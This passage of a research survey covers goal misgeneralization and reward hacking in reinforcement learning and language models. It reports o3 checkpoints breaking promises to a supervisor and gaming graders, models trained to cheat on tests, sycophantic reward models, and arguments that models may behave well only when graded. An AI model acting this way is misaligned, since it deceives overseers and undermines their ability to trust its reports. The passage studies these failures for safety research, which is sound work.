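- The model with separate heads first summarizes the text, without using the objective, and then passes the summary to one of two small networks, one for each objective.
- The adversarial model also has separate heads, plus a network that tries to guess the objective from the summary. Training rewards summaries that make guessing difficult, which should remove information about the prompt type that has no bearing on the reward.

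The table shows their accuracy on mismatched cases, such as judging a response to a harmful prompt by its helpfulness.

| $\rho$ | Base | Separate heads | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When the training data contained no mismatched cases, all three models scored just under 55% on them, compared with 64% to 68% on matched cases. The two more elaborate designs, the model with separate heads and the adversarial model, did slightly worse than the base model. With 10% mismatched cases, the model with separate heads scored 0.4 points higher than the base model, and the adversarial model scored 3.0 points higher. With 20%, the differences were 1.9 and 4.6 points.

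Part of these gains is unrelated to confounding, because the adversarial model also beat the base model by 3.7 points at $\rho = 0.5$, where there was no confounding. Separate heads alone are a more informative baseline. Over that baseline, adversarial training added 0.8 points at $\rho = 0.5$, 2.7 at 0.8 and 2.6 at 0.9, so it helped the model learn more from a small number of mismatched cases, but it could not make up for having no such cases.

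The problem would be harder for real reward models, because preference data rarely record what each annotator was trying to achieve. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that changes to the model have inherent limits, and recommend controlling the features when collecting the data.

### What happens when a policy optimizes the wrong reward

A reward model that is right 95% of the time may still not be good enough to train on. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* showed why in 2022. The researchers simulated three robots and generated 52,326 preferences for each from a known reward. They trained a reward model on these preferences, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

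| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot nearly always approached the mouth from the front in the training data. The correct reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the reward model learned to use the signed difference, which keeps falling below zero after the spoon passes the mouth. The two measures agree in front of the face. Behind the head, where there were few or no training examples, the learned reward is higher than for feeding the person, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the head. The reinforcement learning worked as intended, since this policy averaged 277 under the learned reward, compared with 124 for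 the policy that fed people properly.

Accuracy on new pairs didn't reveal the problem because those pairs came from the same kinds of movement as the training data. Optimizing a policy pushes it beyond that data towards whatever earns the highest score, which may be where the reward model had the fewest training examples. The paper contrasts this with goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when the reward is correct. A language model trained on a reward model's scores can fail in both ways.

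Removing irrelevant inputs from the reward model greatly improved the reaching robot, which had learned to spin its arm because speed happened to correlate slightly with reward. It didn't help the feeding robot, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needed.

### Testing for length and style

In preference data for language models, the features that most often cause concern are length, formatting and agreement with the user. A longer response may contain more information, so length and quality tend to go together. Comparing a reward model's average scores for long and short responses may not show whether it has learned to favour length itself, because length and quality may be tied in those responses too. But a reward model can score any text, so an observer can write the missing combinations, such as long responses of low quality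 and short responses of high quality.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) have a language model rewrite each response to change one feature, but the rewrite also changes other things. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and asked for versions that began with a consonant. One review scored −7.6, and its rewrite scored −5.6. Beginning with a vowel seems to lower the score by 2 points, but the language model had also corrected the typos. Reber and colleagues therefore have it rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. This second rewrite also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

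The method works if the unintended changes are the same in both directions and their effects on the score are additive. Reber and colleagues applied it to leading reward models and found a much smaller effect of length than a comparison of averages suggested. They conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from tied features in the test data.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the same rewriting method to test four reward models for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. People also judged 100 pairs for each feature. The reward models scored the response with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but people preferred lists about as often, so the models' preference was not an error. The models disagreed with the majority of annotators most often about jargon and vagueness, in more than half of the pairs.

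Bharadwaj and colleagues then counted these features in 2,500 examples from the models' training data. When only one response had jargon, annotators had picked it 54.4% of the time. People chose jargon less often in the rewritten pairs, where little else differed. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that features in ordinary responses often occur together with others that nobody controlled for. Jargon may accompany real expertise, for example. Their comparison is consistent with the tie having caused the models' preference, but can't prove it. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was 0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

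Attempts to remove a bias from a reward model can reverse it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct answer. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. An older model preferred the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, preferred the correct answer less often when it was long, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above it.

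Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour agreement with the user, by adding a wrong answer to the user's question. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without this suggestion. On these questions, the five models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers then tried to remove the part of each model's internal activity associated with agreement. This method had reduced length bias, but it could not reduce harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems. Agreeing with the user and giving the right answer seem to be tied inside the models as well as in the data.

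*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) deliberately tied the phrase "Yes, you are right" to correct answers in the training data. A standard reward model was then highly sensitive to changes in how often the two occurred together. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) looked for the same effect in public reward models, using many prompts that contained a misconception, each with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for a significant share of the prompts. This is weaker evidence about agreement itself, because the two groups may also differ in other ways.

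Correcting a reward for one feature can also shift a policy towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model on a reward model's scores minus a penalty for length. With the largest penalty, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of words), as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither change occurred without the penalty. According to the researchers, this happened because penalizing length discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher.

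Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses may not reveal whether the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction to the same reward model can succeed, shift the problem to another feature or make the responses worse overall, depending only on which language model is trained with that reward model. The scores on the fixed set are identical in all three cases, even if the test has access to the true reward. The proof constructs an example, so it doesn't show how often this happens. To tell these outcomes apart, developers have to examine the trained language model's responses and measure features other than the one they corrected. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with all the evidence needed to show that it had worked.

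## Language models trained where the grader and the developer agree

Developers who suspect that a reward model favours long answers can collect the missing comparisons, such as a concise right answer against a long wrong one. But no new example can separate the reward from the grader's score, because in reinforcement learning that score is the reward. The grader, which scores what the language model writes, may be a program that runs tests on code, a reward model, or another language model with a list of criteria.

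| What the model does | Grader's score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the developers want | High | High |
| What the developers want | Low | Low |
| Something else | High | High |
| Something else | Low | Low |

If the grader never makes a mistake, "do what the developers want" and "do what the grader will score highly" earn the same reward in every episode. If it does make mistakes, every episode that separates the two goals rewards the wrong one, doing what the grader will score highly. In the mouse's case, a maze with the cheese outside the corner rewarded the intended goal of seeking the cheese.

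The training data never include a high reward for an act that the grader scores low. This combination cannot occur because the reward is the grader's score, so its absence is a structural violation of positivity. Developers who notice a mistake can correct the grader, but the corrected score then becomes the reward, and the data again cannot distinguish the two goals.

Adding more kinds of tasks doesn't by itself distinguish the goal of doing what the developers want from the goal of scoring highly. If developers add chemistry problems to a training set of programming problems, a trick for passing one program's tests would earn nothing in chemistry, so variety does help against narrow proxies. But the chemistry problems have graders too. If all the graders are accurate, the correlation between being wanted and being scored highly is 1, both within each subject and across all of them.

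*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without doing this, by learning habits that happen to score well. A model may even cheat out of habit, for example by marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about its reward. A clearer case of reward-seeking is a late checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The user asked it for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

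### Imitating the evaluator

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a version of the problem for AI systems that answer questions. One of its examples is a system that learns to say whether code is correct from the labels of a human engineer. Let $Y$ be the truth and $D$ the system's answer. The engineer doesn't always know $Y$, so the best she can do is to reward answers that match her own best guess:

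$$U = 1 \;\text{ if }\; D = \arg\max_y P(Y=y \mid \text{what the engineer observes}), \quad\text{and } U = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The paper uses the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that gives the evaluator's best guess. An honest agent instead gives the answer it considers most probable.

| Code | Engineer's label | Honest answer | Evaluation simulator's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
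| Works | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Has an obvious bug | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Has a flaw too subtle for the engineer | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

If training includes no subtle flaws, the engineer's labels are always right and the two agents earn the same reward. Theorem 5.2 generalizes this to any evaluator that makes no mistakes on the training distributions but makes some on another distribution. If the training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. This is the paper's Lemma 1 on goal misgeneralization, with honest answers as the intended goal and the evaluator's answers as the proxy.

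Including subtly flawed code in training is worse than leaving it out, because the engineer would label it correct and an honest answer would lose reward. According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally there is an evaluation simulator. Unpredictable mistakes do less damage because if the engineer mislabels, say, one piece of code in twenty at random, the true answer is still the most likely to earn reward. Eliminating the predictable mistakes therefore removes the guarantee of dishonesty, but dishonesty remains possible.

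Most of the paper's assumptions make the developers' task easier. The evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world, the agent and the developers think in terms of the same variables, and every question is about the value of one of those variables. The paper also proves that a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when its answers are true. Rewarding true answers therefore gives such an agent the right incentive during training, but this doesn't establish how it will behave outside training.

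### Is training indifferent?

Theorem 5.2 would not apply to a training method that reliably preferred honest agents. According to the paper's abstract, the methods it covers depend "only on agent behaviour". Real training also depends on the network's design and its starting parameters. The resulting preferences can be strong, as with the mice, which usually learned to seek the corner before the cheese.

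It's hard to say whether training favours honest language models or evaluation simulators. An evaluation simulator for code needs to model both the engineer and the code, while an honest agent needs to model only the code. If training favours simple solutions, this seems to favour honesty. But a language model has been trained on a great deal of text by engineers before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have a good model of them. Honesty might then be harder to learn, because it requires the model to report its own view when it has mostly been trained to predict other people's.

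The starting model's existing tendencies also affect the outcome of training. The research group Geodesic studies this effect in a toy model of reinforcement learning and describes the dynamics as "rich-get-richer". If a model already answers honestly most of the time, training has many honest answers to reinforce. Any particular training run is therefore unlikely to be indifferent between the two agents. But developers would need to know which agent a run favours before they could rely on it, and they can't learn this from the training scores because both agents score the same.

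### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found a way to tell the two goals apart after training. A reward-seeker's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. If we change that belief so that it conflicts with what the model believes the developers want, the model has to choose between the grader's reward and the developers' wishes.

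Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, though it would be the simplest way to change the model's belief about that preference. The model may not believe the statement, or may recognize a test. When the researchers tried this, one model recognized the stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead. Another sided with users, reasoning that graders would reward this.

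To instill the belief, the researchers wrote many synthetic documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, that treated it as an established fact, and trained the model further on them. One belief alone would prove little, though. Suppose the documents state that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and the model starts to use them more. The model may be trying to please the grader, it may have concluded that users want comprehensions too, or training on text about comprehensions may simply have made it more likely to use them.

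The solution was to train two copies of the model. In a shorter account of the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers give the formula. Let $f$ be a feature, such as using comprehensions, and $\neg f$ its opposite, such as using ordinary loops. One copy learns that the grader prefers $f$ and the developers $\neg f$, written $(G_f, D_{\neg f})$, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often they use $f$:

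$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Three idealized models show how it works:

| What the model follows | First copy: grader prefers comprehensions, developers prefer loops | Second copy: the reverse | Grader gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The grader | Comprehensions | Loops | +100 points |
| The developers | Loops | Comprehensions | −100 points |
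| Its own habit of using comprehensions | Comprehensions | Comprehensions | 0 |

Both copies read about both features, so any effect of merely reading about comprehensions should largely cancel out. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the model might care about neither party or about both equally. To help tell these apart, the researchers also compared the grader with users and with a fictional EU law that few models would have reason to care about, and they compared pairs that left out the grader, such as users and developers.

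In training, what the grader rewards and what the developers want go together, and a capable model will believe that they do. The documents create the missing variation by setting the model's beliefs about each independently, much as an experimenter assigns treatments instead of waiting for doctors to vary them. The model isn't rewarded for siding with the grader or against it, so the test provides evidence about the goal it has learned without teaching the model the intended one.

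### What the o3 checkpoints did

The researchers applied the method to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3's capabilities, before any safety training. They used three coding style choices and 14 sets of coding tasks, and measured each gap from about 1,800 responses. Averaged over the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints. Comparisons between other parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more obedient to whoever the documents described. The trend was much stronger on some sets of tasks than on others.

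Coding style is harmless, so a second test used honesty instead. In these documents, either the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The model explicitly promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then works on a task that it can't finish without that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

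| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint often stated in its reasoning that it was making this choice. It had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents, so teaching it that cheating pays had little effect. When it instead believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it mostly kept its word, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership preferred the task to be finished. A developer who saw only those runs would have thought the model was honest.

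In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, whichever party supposedly wanted honesty. The gap between the two copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone. A second test, in which the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, also showed a small gap early and a large one late.

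o3's actual goal is unknown, so the researchers checked the method on models whose dispositions they did know. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to be sycophantic, one towards users, one towards the grader and one towards OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party for all three. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on its tests. Its mean gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a similar version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which fitted Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

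### How far the results go

The figures describe unreleased OpenAI checkpoints without safety training, and the upward trend appeared on only some tasks. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. In ordinary chat, a model might follow rough ideas of what users like, but it might reason about graders when a task resembles its training environments.

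The documents may change more than the model's beliefs. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which documents that discussed cheating for reward, without demonstrating it, raised or lowered how often a model cheated. Comparing two copies cancels out any effects the two sets of documents share, but documents in which a grader rewards cheating could have effects that the reverse documents don't.

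It's also unclear how general the finding is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Models differ in the amount and kind of reinforcement learning they undergo, so this casts little doubt on the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that any such training will produce a reward-seeker.

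Even a large gap does not reveal the underlying motive. A model might value the grader's approval for itself, or might seek it to avoid modification and so protect some other goal. The definition deliberately covers both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* draws further distinctions, for instance between models that seek reward over the whole episode and models that seek the return on each action, and sees no reason to single out reward-seeking among them. When researchers first read o3's reasoning, a common reaction was that the model was just seeking reward on the current episode, and that this made the results less worrying. One of them replies in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* that the right interpretation is "we can't tell what it is".

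Reading a model's reasoning cannot replace the test. In other evaluations by Højmark and colleagues, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of runs but took the action that suited the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of runs, a checkpoint took that action without reasoning explicitly about graders.

### Traits that never vary

Why would reward-seeking grow if an accurate grader pays the same for doing what is wanted? Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, offer a way to keep track of such changes. Let $s_t(x,a)$ measure how strongly a response $a$ to a prompt $x$ shows some trait at step $t$ of training, and let $T_t$ be its average over the model's responses. One step of training multiplies the probability of each response by

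$$\omega_t(x,a) = \frac{P_{t+1}(x,a)}{P_t(x,a)}.$$

The average of the trait then changes by

$$\Delta T_t = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t) + E[\omega_t\, \Delta s_t].$$

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. The covariance is the effect of selection, and is positive if training makes responses with the trait more likely. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the score of a given response. It is zero for any trait visible in the text, because a flattering reply remains flattering however the model changes. It may not be zero for a trait inside the model, such as a pattern of activity in its network.

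For a trait visible in the text, the derivation takes one line. Since the new probabilities are the old ones times $\omega_t$, and $\omega_t$ averages 1,

$$T_{t+1} - T_t = E[\omega_t s] - E[\omega_t]\,E[s] = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega_t, s).$$

The derivation also assumes that any response with zero probability before the step still has zero probability after it. This is Dawid and Constantinou's positivity condition, applied to successive versions of a model.

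Suppose a response either has the trait or doesn't, a share $p$ of responses have it, and $\bar\omega_1$ and $\bar\omega_0$ are the averages of $\omega_t$ with and without it. The covariance is then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\omega_t, s) = p(1-p)(\bar\omega_1 - \bar\omega_0).$$

If the difference in brackets is 0.2, one step has the following effect:

| Share of responses with the trait | Change in the share |
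| --- | --- |
| 50% | +5 points |
| 10% | +1.8 points |
| 1% | +0.2 points |
| 0% or 100% | None |

Training cannot select for a trait that no response shows, however useful it would be, or against a trait that every response shows. Soubki and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 8,192 combinations of prompt and response, where they could calculate everything exactly. They also observed what they call hitchhiking, in which a trait that had no effect on the reward still became more common if good responses tended to have it, and less common if they tended not to.

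*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related argument that the reward function evaluates only the motives the model tries out. Likewise, the reward function could not evaluate how the mouse would respond to cheese in a side passage it never entered.

### Following wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues also tried the equation on a small language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered arithmetic questions with four options, and each prompt mentioned that another person had suggested one of them. Only correct answers earned a reward, whether or not they matched the suggestion. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right in training, from 10% to 90%, and ran 100 updates with 16 new questions each. They then measured how far the model's answers moved towards a wrong suggestion on 512 other questions.

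By the end of training, the model followed almost every wrong hint if hints had been right at least half the time in training. If they had been right 10% or 25% of the time, or had been absent, hints had close to no effect. The Price equation accounted for the changes to within 0.033 on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the hint.

The result for 50% is surprising, because the hint was wrong in half the training questions. In the mouse experiment, it was enough for the proxy and the goal to differ in 10% of the mazes. A likely reason is that the mouse could reach the cheese easily once it looked for it, while a very small language model may struggle with $(36+22) \times 6$. If the model would otherwise get fewer than half the answers right, it does better by following the hint than by trying to calculate. At 25%, the hint is no better than a random guess among four options. So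 whether a model learns the proxy depends on how well it could do without it, as well as on how often the proxy and the goal differ in training.

The researchers describe the equation as a way to explain changes after they happen. It can't forecast a training run, because each step changes the covariances that determine the next one. In a separate experiment, they tracked 15 features of a larger model's internal activity as it trained on mathematics problems. Features that were associated with correct answers at the start generally grew stronger but levelled off after three to five steps, while the model's accuracy kept improving.

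### Selection between two motives

Suppose a model sometimes reasons about how to please the developers and sometimes about how to please the grader, and an accurate grader rates the resulting responses equally good. Then $\bar\omega_1$ and $\bar\omega_0$ in the equation are equal on average, so the covariance is zero and training exerts no direct pressure towards either motive.

That offers little protection. The share of responses with each motive can drift by chance, or one motive may become more common because it occurs alongside another trait that earns rewards. And if the model reasons silently, the motive behind a given response could change while the text stays the same. That change would belong to the transmission term.

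Two things would give reward-seeking a direct advantage. The first is a grader with predictable mistakes, as in Theorem 5.1, because a model trying to please the grader will exploit the mistakes it notices, while one trying to please the developers will not. The second is faster learning, which could help even if the grader makes no mistakes. A model that considers what the grader is likely to check may work out sooner what the task requires, and so get more reward while it is still learning.

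### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

If thinking about the grader does help, training on more kinds of tasks could make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model. Let $p$ be the probability that the model reasons about reward, $a$ its average reward when it does, and $b$ its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. The expected reward is

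$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

Training increases $p$ at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)(a-b)$, the same kind of product as in the Price equation. But it also improves the specific skills, which raises $b$ and closes the gap between $a$ and $b$. Reward-seeking becomes dominant only if $p$ rises sharply before that gap closes.

If the same amount of training is spread over $n$ kinds of tasks and the specific skills don't transfer, each skill gets only $1/n$ of the practice, so the gap lasts $n$ times as long. The habit of thinking about the grader applies to every task, so it still gets all of the practice.

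For a rough estimate, suppose that reasoning about the grader earns 0.8 from the start on every kind of task, that the specific skills start at 0.2, and that training adjusts both at the same speed. If the model initially reasons about the grader in 1% of its responses, then with enough training reward-seeking takes over once there are more than about 26 kinds of tasks. If it starts at 0.1%, reward-seeking can still take over, but the threshold rises to about 260. *Physics of RL* reports a similar relationship in its simulations, where the threshold is nearly a straight line when the number of kinds of tasks and the initial rate are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

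Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general framework for explaining why traits become more common in training. It too predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

The argument's weak point is that wanting to do what the developers intend also works across environments, as do careful reading and arithmetic. Variety gives general strategies an advantage over specific ones, but it favours pleasing the grader over pleasing the developers only if pleasing the grader earns more reward or was more common to begin with. That depends on how accurate the graders are, whether thinking about them helps, and what habits the model had before reinforcement learning. The o3 results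 can't settle this because they compare stages of a single run rather than runs with different amounts of variety.

Adding variety to the training data doesn't remove the grader's approval as a proxy, because that proxy works in every task. This is awkward for an auditor, since variety is the standard remedy for a proxy such as the corner of the maze. Greater variety probably does remove proxies that work in only a few kinds of tasks.

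### Conditions that hold in every episode

A grader scores every episode of reinforcement learning, because the model learns from the score. A grader is therefore always present in training, just as the floor is always grey in the training levels. The data show only what earns a reward when a grader is present. A model that always does what the developers want fits the data perfectly, and so does a model that does what they want only when it is being graded.

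Højmark and colleagues expect these two models to differ most where nobody checks the results. Without a grader, a reward-seeker's goal is undefined. If the model sought approval only to protect some other goal, it has no reason to behave well once graders can no longer affect that goal.

Even if every training episode is graded, the model's beliefs about whether it is being graded can vary. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes. If the model really gave no thought to grading in most of the others, those episodes provide some of the missing variation. A model that behaves badly whenever it isn't thinking about graders will do so in some of them, and the grader will mark it down. This works only as long as such episodes are common. They will become rarer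 as models get better at recognizing their circumstances, and training will then come close to violating positivity.

Simulation may be a constant in the same way. A model usually practises operating computers in an isolated copy, where deleting a database harms nobody. If it only practises this way, it loses no reward for treating every environment as a simulation. The developers can make the copy look like a real company's network, but they will not train a model by letting it damage real networks. If everything that looked real in training turned out to be harmless, a model could reasonably learn that a realistic appearance is no evidence that an environment is real. The remedy is to have the grader penalize damage in the simulation as if it were real, so that the model loses reward for carelessness whether or not it treats the environment as a simulation.

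Ordinary safety tests share these constants, since a test has to score the model's behaviour and usually takes place in a simulation. A reward-seeker that recognizes the test will do well on it. Contrastive training avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't rely on a prompt that the model might distrust. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same method could measure other dispositions. They varied what the grader rewards. One could also try to vary whether the model believes a grader exists, by training one copy on documents in which nobody checks deployed models' work and another on documents in which somebody always does.

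## Adding the missing variation, or narrowing the claim

When two features are tied in the training data, the designers can train the agent in situations that separate them, or they can claim less about what the agent will do. The first option requires them to know which features are tied, produce the missing combination, and reward it correctly.

### When the designers know what is tied

If the cheese is always in the corner, the designers can put it in a random place in each maze. In most mazes, going to the cheese is then different from going to the corner. Ordinary training needed only about 10% of mazes to be like this.

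The new mazes help only if their rewards are right. Suppose a programmer who knew the cheese would always be in the top-left square wrote a reward of 1 for reaching that square. This reward is correct in every original maze, but once the cheese moves, it trains the mouse to ignore the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels, and warn that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. After adding variation, an auditor should therefore recheck the reward, starting with the new combinations.

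Randomizing the cheese's position can also remove a useful habit. If the mouse sees only part of the maze, and deployed mazes usually have the cheese in the corner, it makes sense to look there first. A mouse trained with the cheese placed at random would have no reason to learn this habit.

A language model can help find features that always occur together in the training data. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained a simulated mouse for 50 million steps with the cheese in or near the upper right corner. They showed GPT-4 a sample of the mouse's routes and asked how the training might fail. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. It also suggested varying the location.

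The researchers assumed that the designers might be unable to train in the new mazes, so they used those mazes only to learn a reward. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of routes, a reward model learned from its preferences, and the mouse finished its training in the original mazes with the learned reward. This improved performance for seven of the ten sizes of region in which the cheese could appear. The learned reward did not help when the cheese was always in the corner itself. In those mazes, even a perfect reward for cheese would not have penalized a mouse that wanted the corner, so the agent itself has to encounter the missing situations during training.

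*GRADUS* (Ping, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates missing combinations for language model agents that use tools, such as an airline's booking system. Other methods often have a model propose tasks and keep only those it solves immediately, which biases the training data towards easy cases. *GRADUS* extracts the system's rules, combines them into tasks, and tracks which combinations of outcomes the training set still lacks. Training on these tasks improved a model with 30 billion parameters from 59% to 89% on a standard test. The researchers wanted a more capable agent, but designers could use the same kind of tracking to distinguish between an agent's possible goals.

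### When nobody knows what is tied

Designers cannot randomize a feature they haven't thought of. In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit marked locations in the right order. It trained alongside a bot that visited them in that order, and it learned to follow the bot. With a new bot built to take a bad route, the agent kept following and did far worse than if it had moved at random, even though it could observe its penalties. Nobody had designed this environment to produce the failure, unlike those in the coin and cheese experiments.

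Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose searching for situations in which the agent falls far short of the best achievable result. This shortfall is the policy's regret:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

If the cheese is ten steps away and the mouse runs to an empty corner instead, its regret is about 0.91 with a discount factor of 0.99. If a wall makes the cheese unreachable, the regret is zero, because no policy could do better. Searching for mazes with low returns instead of high regret would turn up many of these impossible mazes. The researchers show that training on the mazes with the lowest returns can still produce the wrong goal.

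Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of levels, so failures in rare levels hardly count. Minimax regret training adds an adversary, an algorithm that chooses the distribution $\Lambda$ on which the current policy has the most regret. The aim is a policy that does well even then:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues says that if training gets within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum, the policy's average return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The proof is short:

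1. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in every level. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any distribution the adversary could choose.
3. The adversary could choose the deployment distribution, so the policy's regret there is also at most $\varepsilon$.

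Under minimax regret, an adversary chooses the mazes, and it can make all of them like the one with the cheese ten steps away. A mouse that always runs to the corner therefore has a regret of at least 0.91, however rare distinguishing mazes were in the original distribution.

The proof doesn't use the proxy goal, so the designers don't need to know that corners are the problem. But the guarantee covers only the levels available to the adversary. If every available level has yellow cheese, a mouse that seeks yellow things has no regret. The guarantee also weakens if the adversary is imperfect, or if the agent cannot see everything about its level.

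### How well the search works

The researchers tested two existing methods of this kind. Prioritized level replay samples levels from the ordinary training distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on the stored levels. ACCEL does the same but also makes random edits to the stored levels and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret.

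Both methods usually worked with a smaller share of distinguishing levels than ordinary training needed. With the cheese in the corner, for example, both still worked when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. The adversary found the rare levels and made them a much larger share of the training.

The main difficulty is estimating regret, because nobody knows the best possible return in a complicated level. For a practical estimate, the researchers took the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level and subtracted its latest average. They also calculated regret exactly, which was possible because their mazes were simple. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every non-zero share they tested, down to 0.001%.

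With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the game of keys and chests. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, and the distinguishing ones had ten keys and three chests. Suppose each chest is worth 1, and in a distinguishing level the agent wastes so much time on keys that it has never opened more than one chest. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 2, because it could have opened all three. But its best return so far and its latest average are both 1, so its estimated regret is zero and the adversary doesn't select the level. An ordinary level where the agent once opened three chests and now averages 2.5 has an estimated regret of 0.5, so the adversary would favor that level instead.

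Neither method could help if there were no distinguishing levels to find. Replay can only repeat levels the training distribution has produced, so it can repair a near violation of positivity but not a structural one. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When edits could do this, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even if the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, because the edits had enlarged the support.

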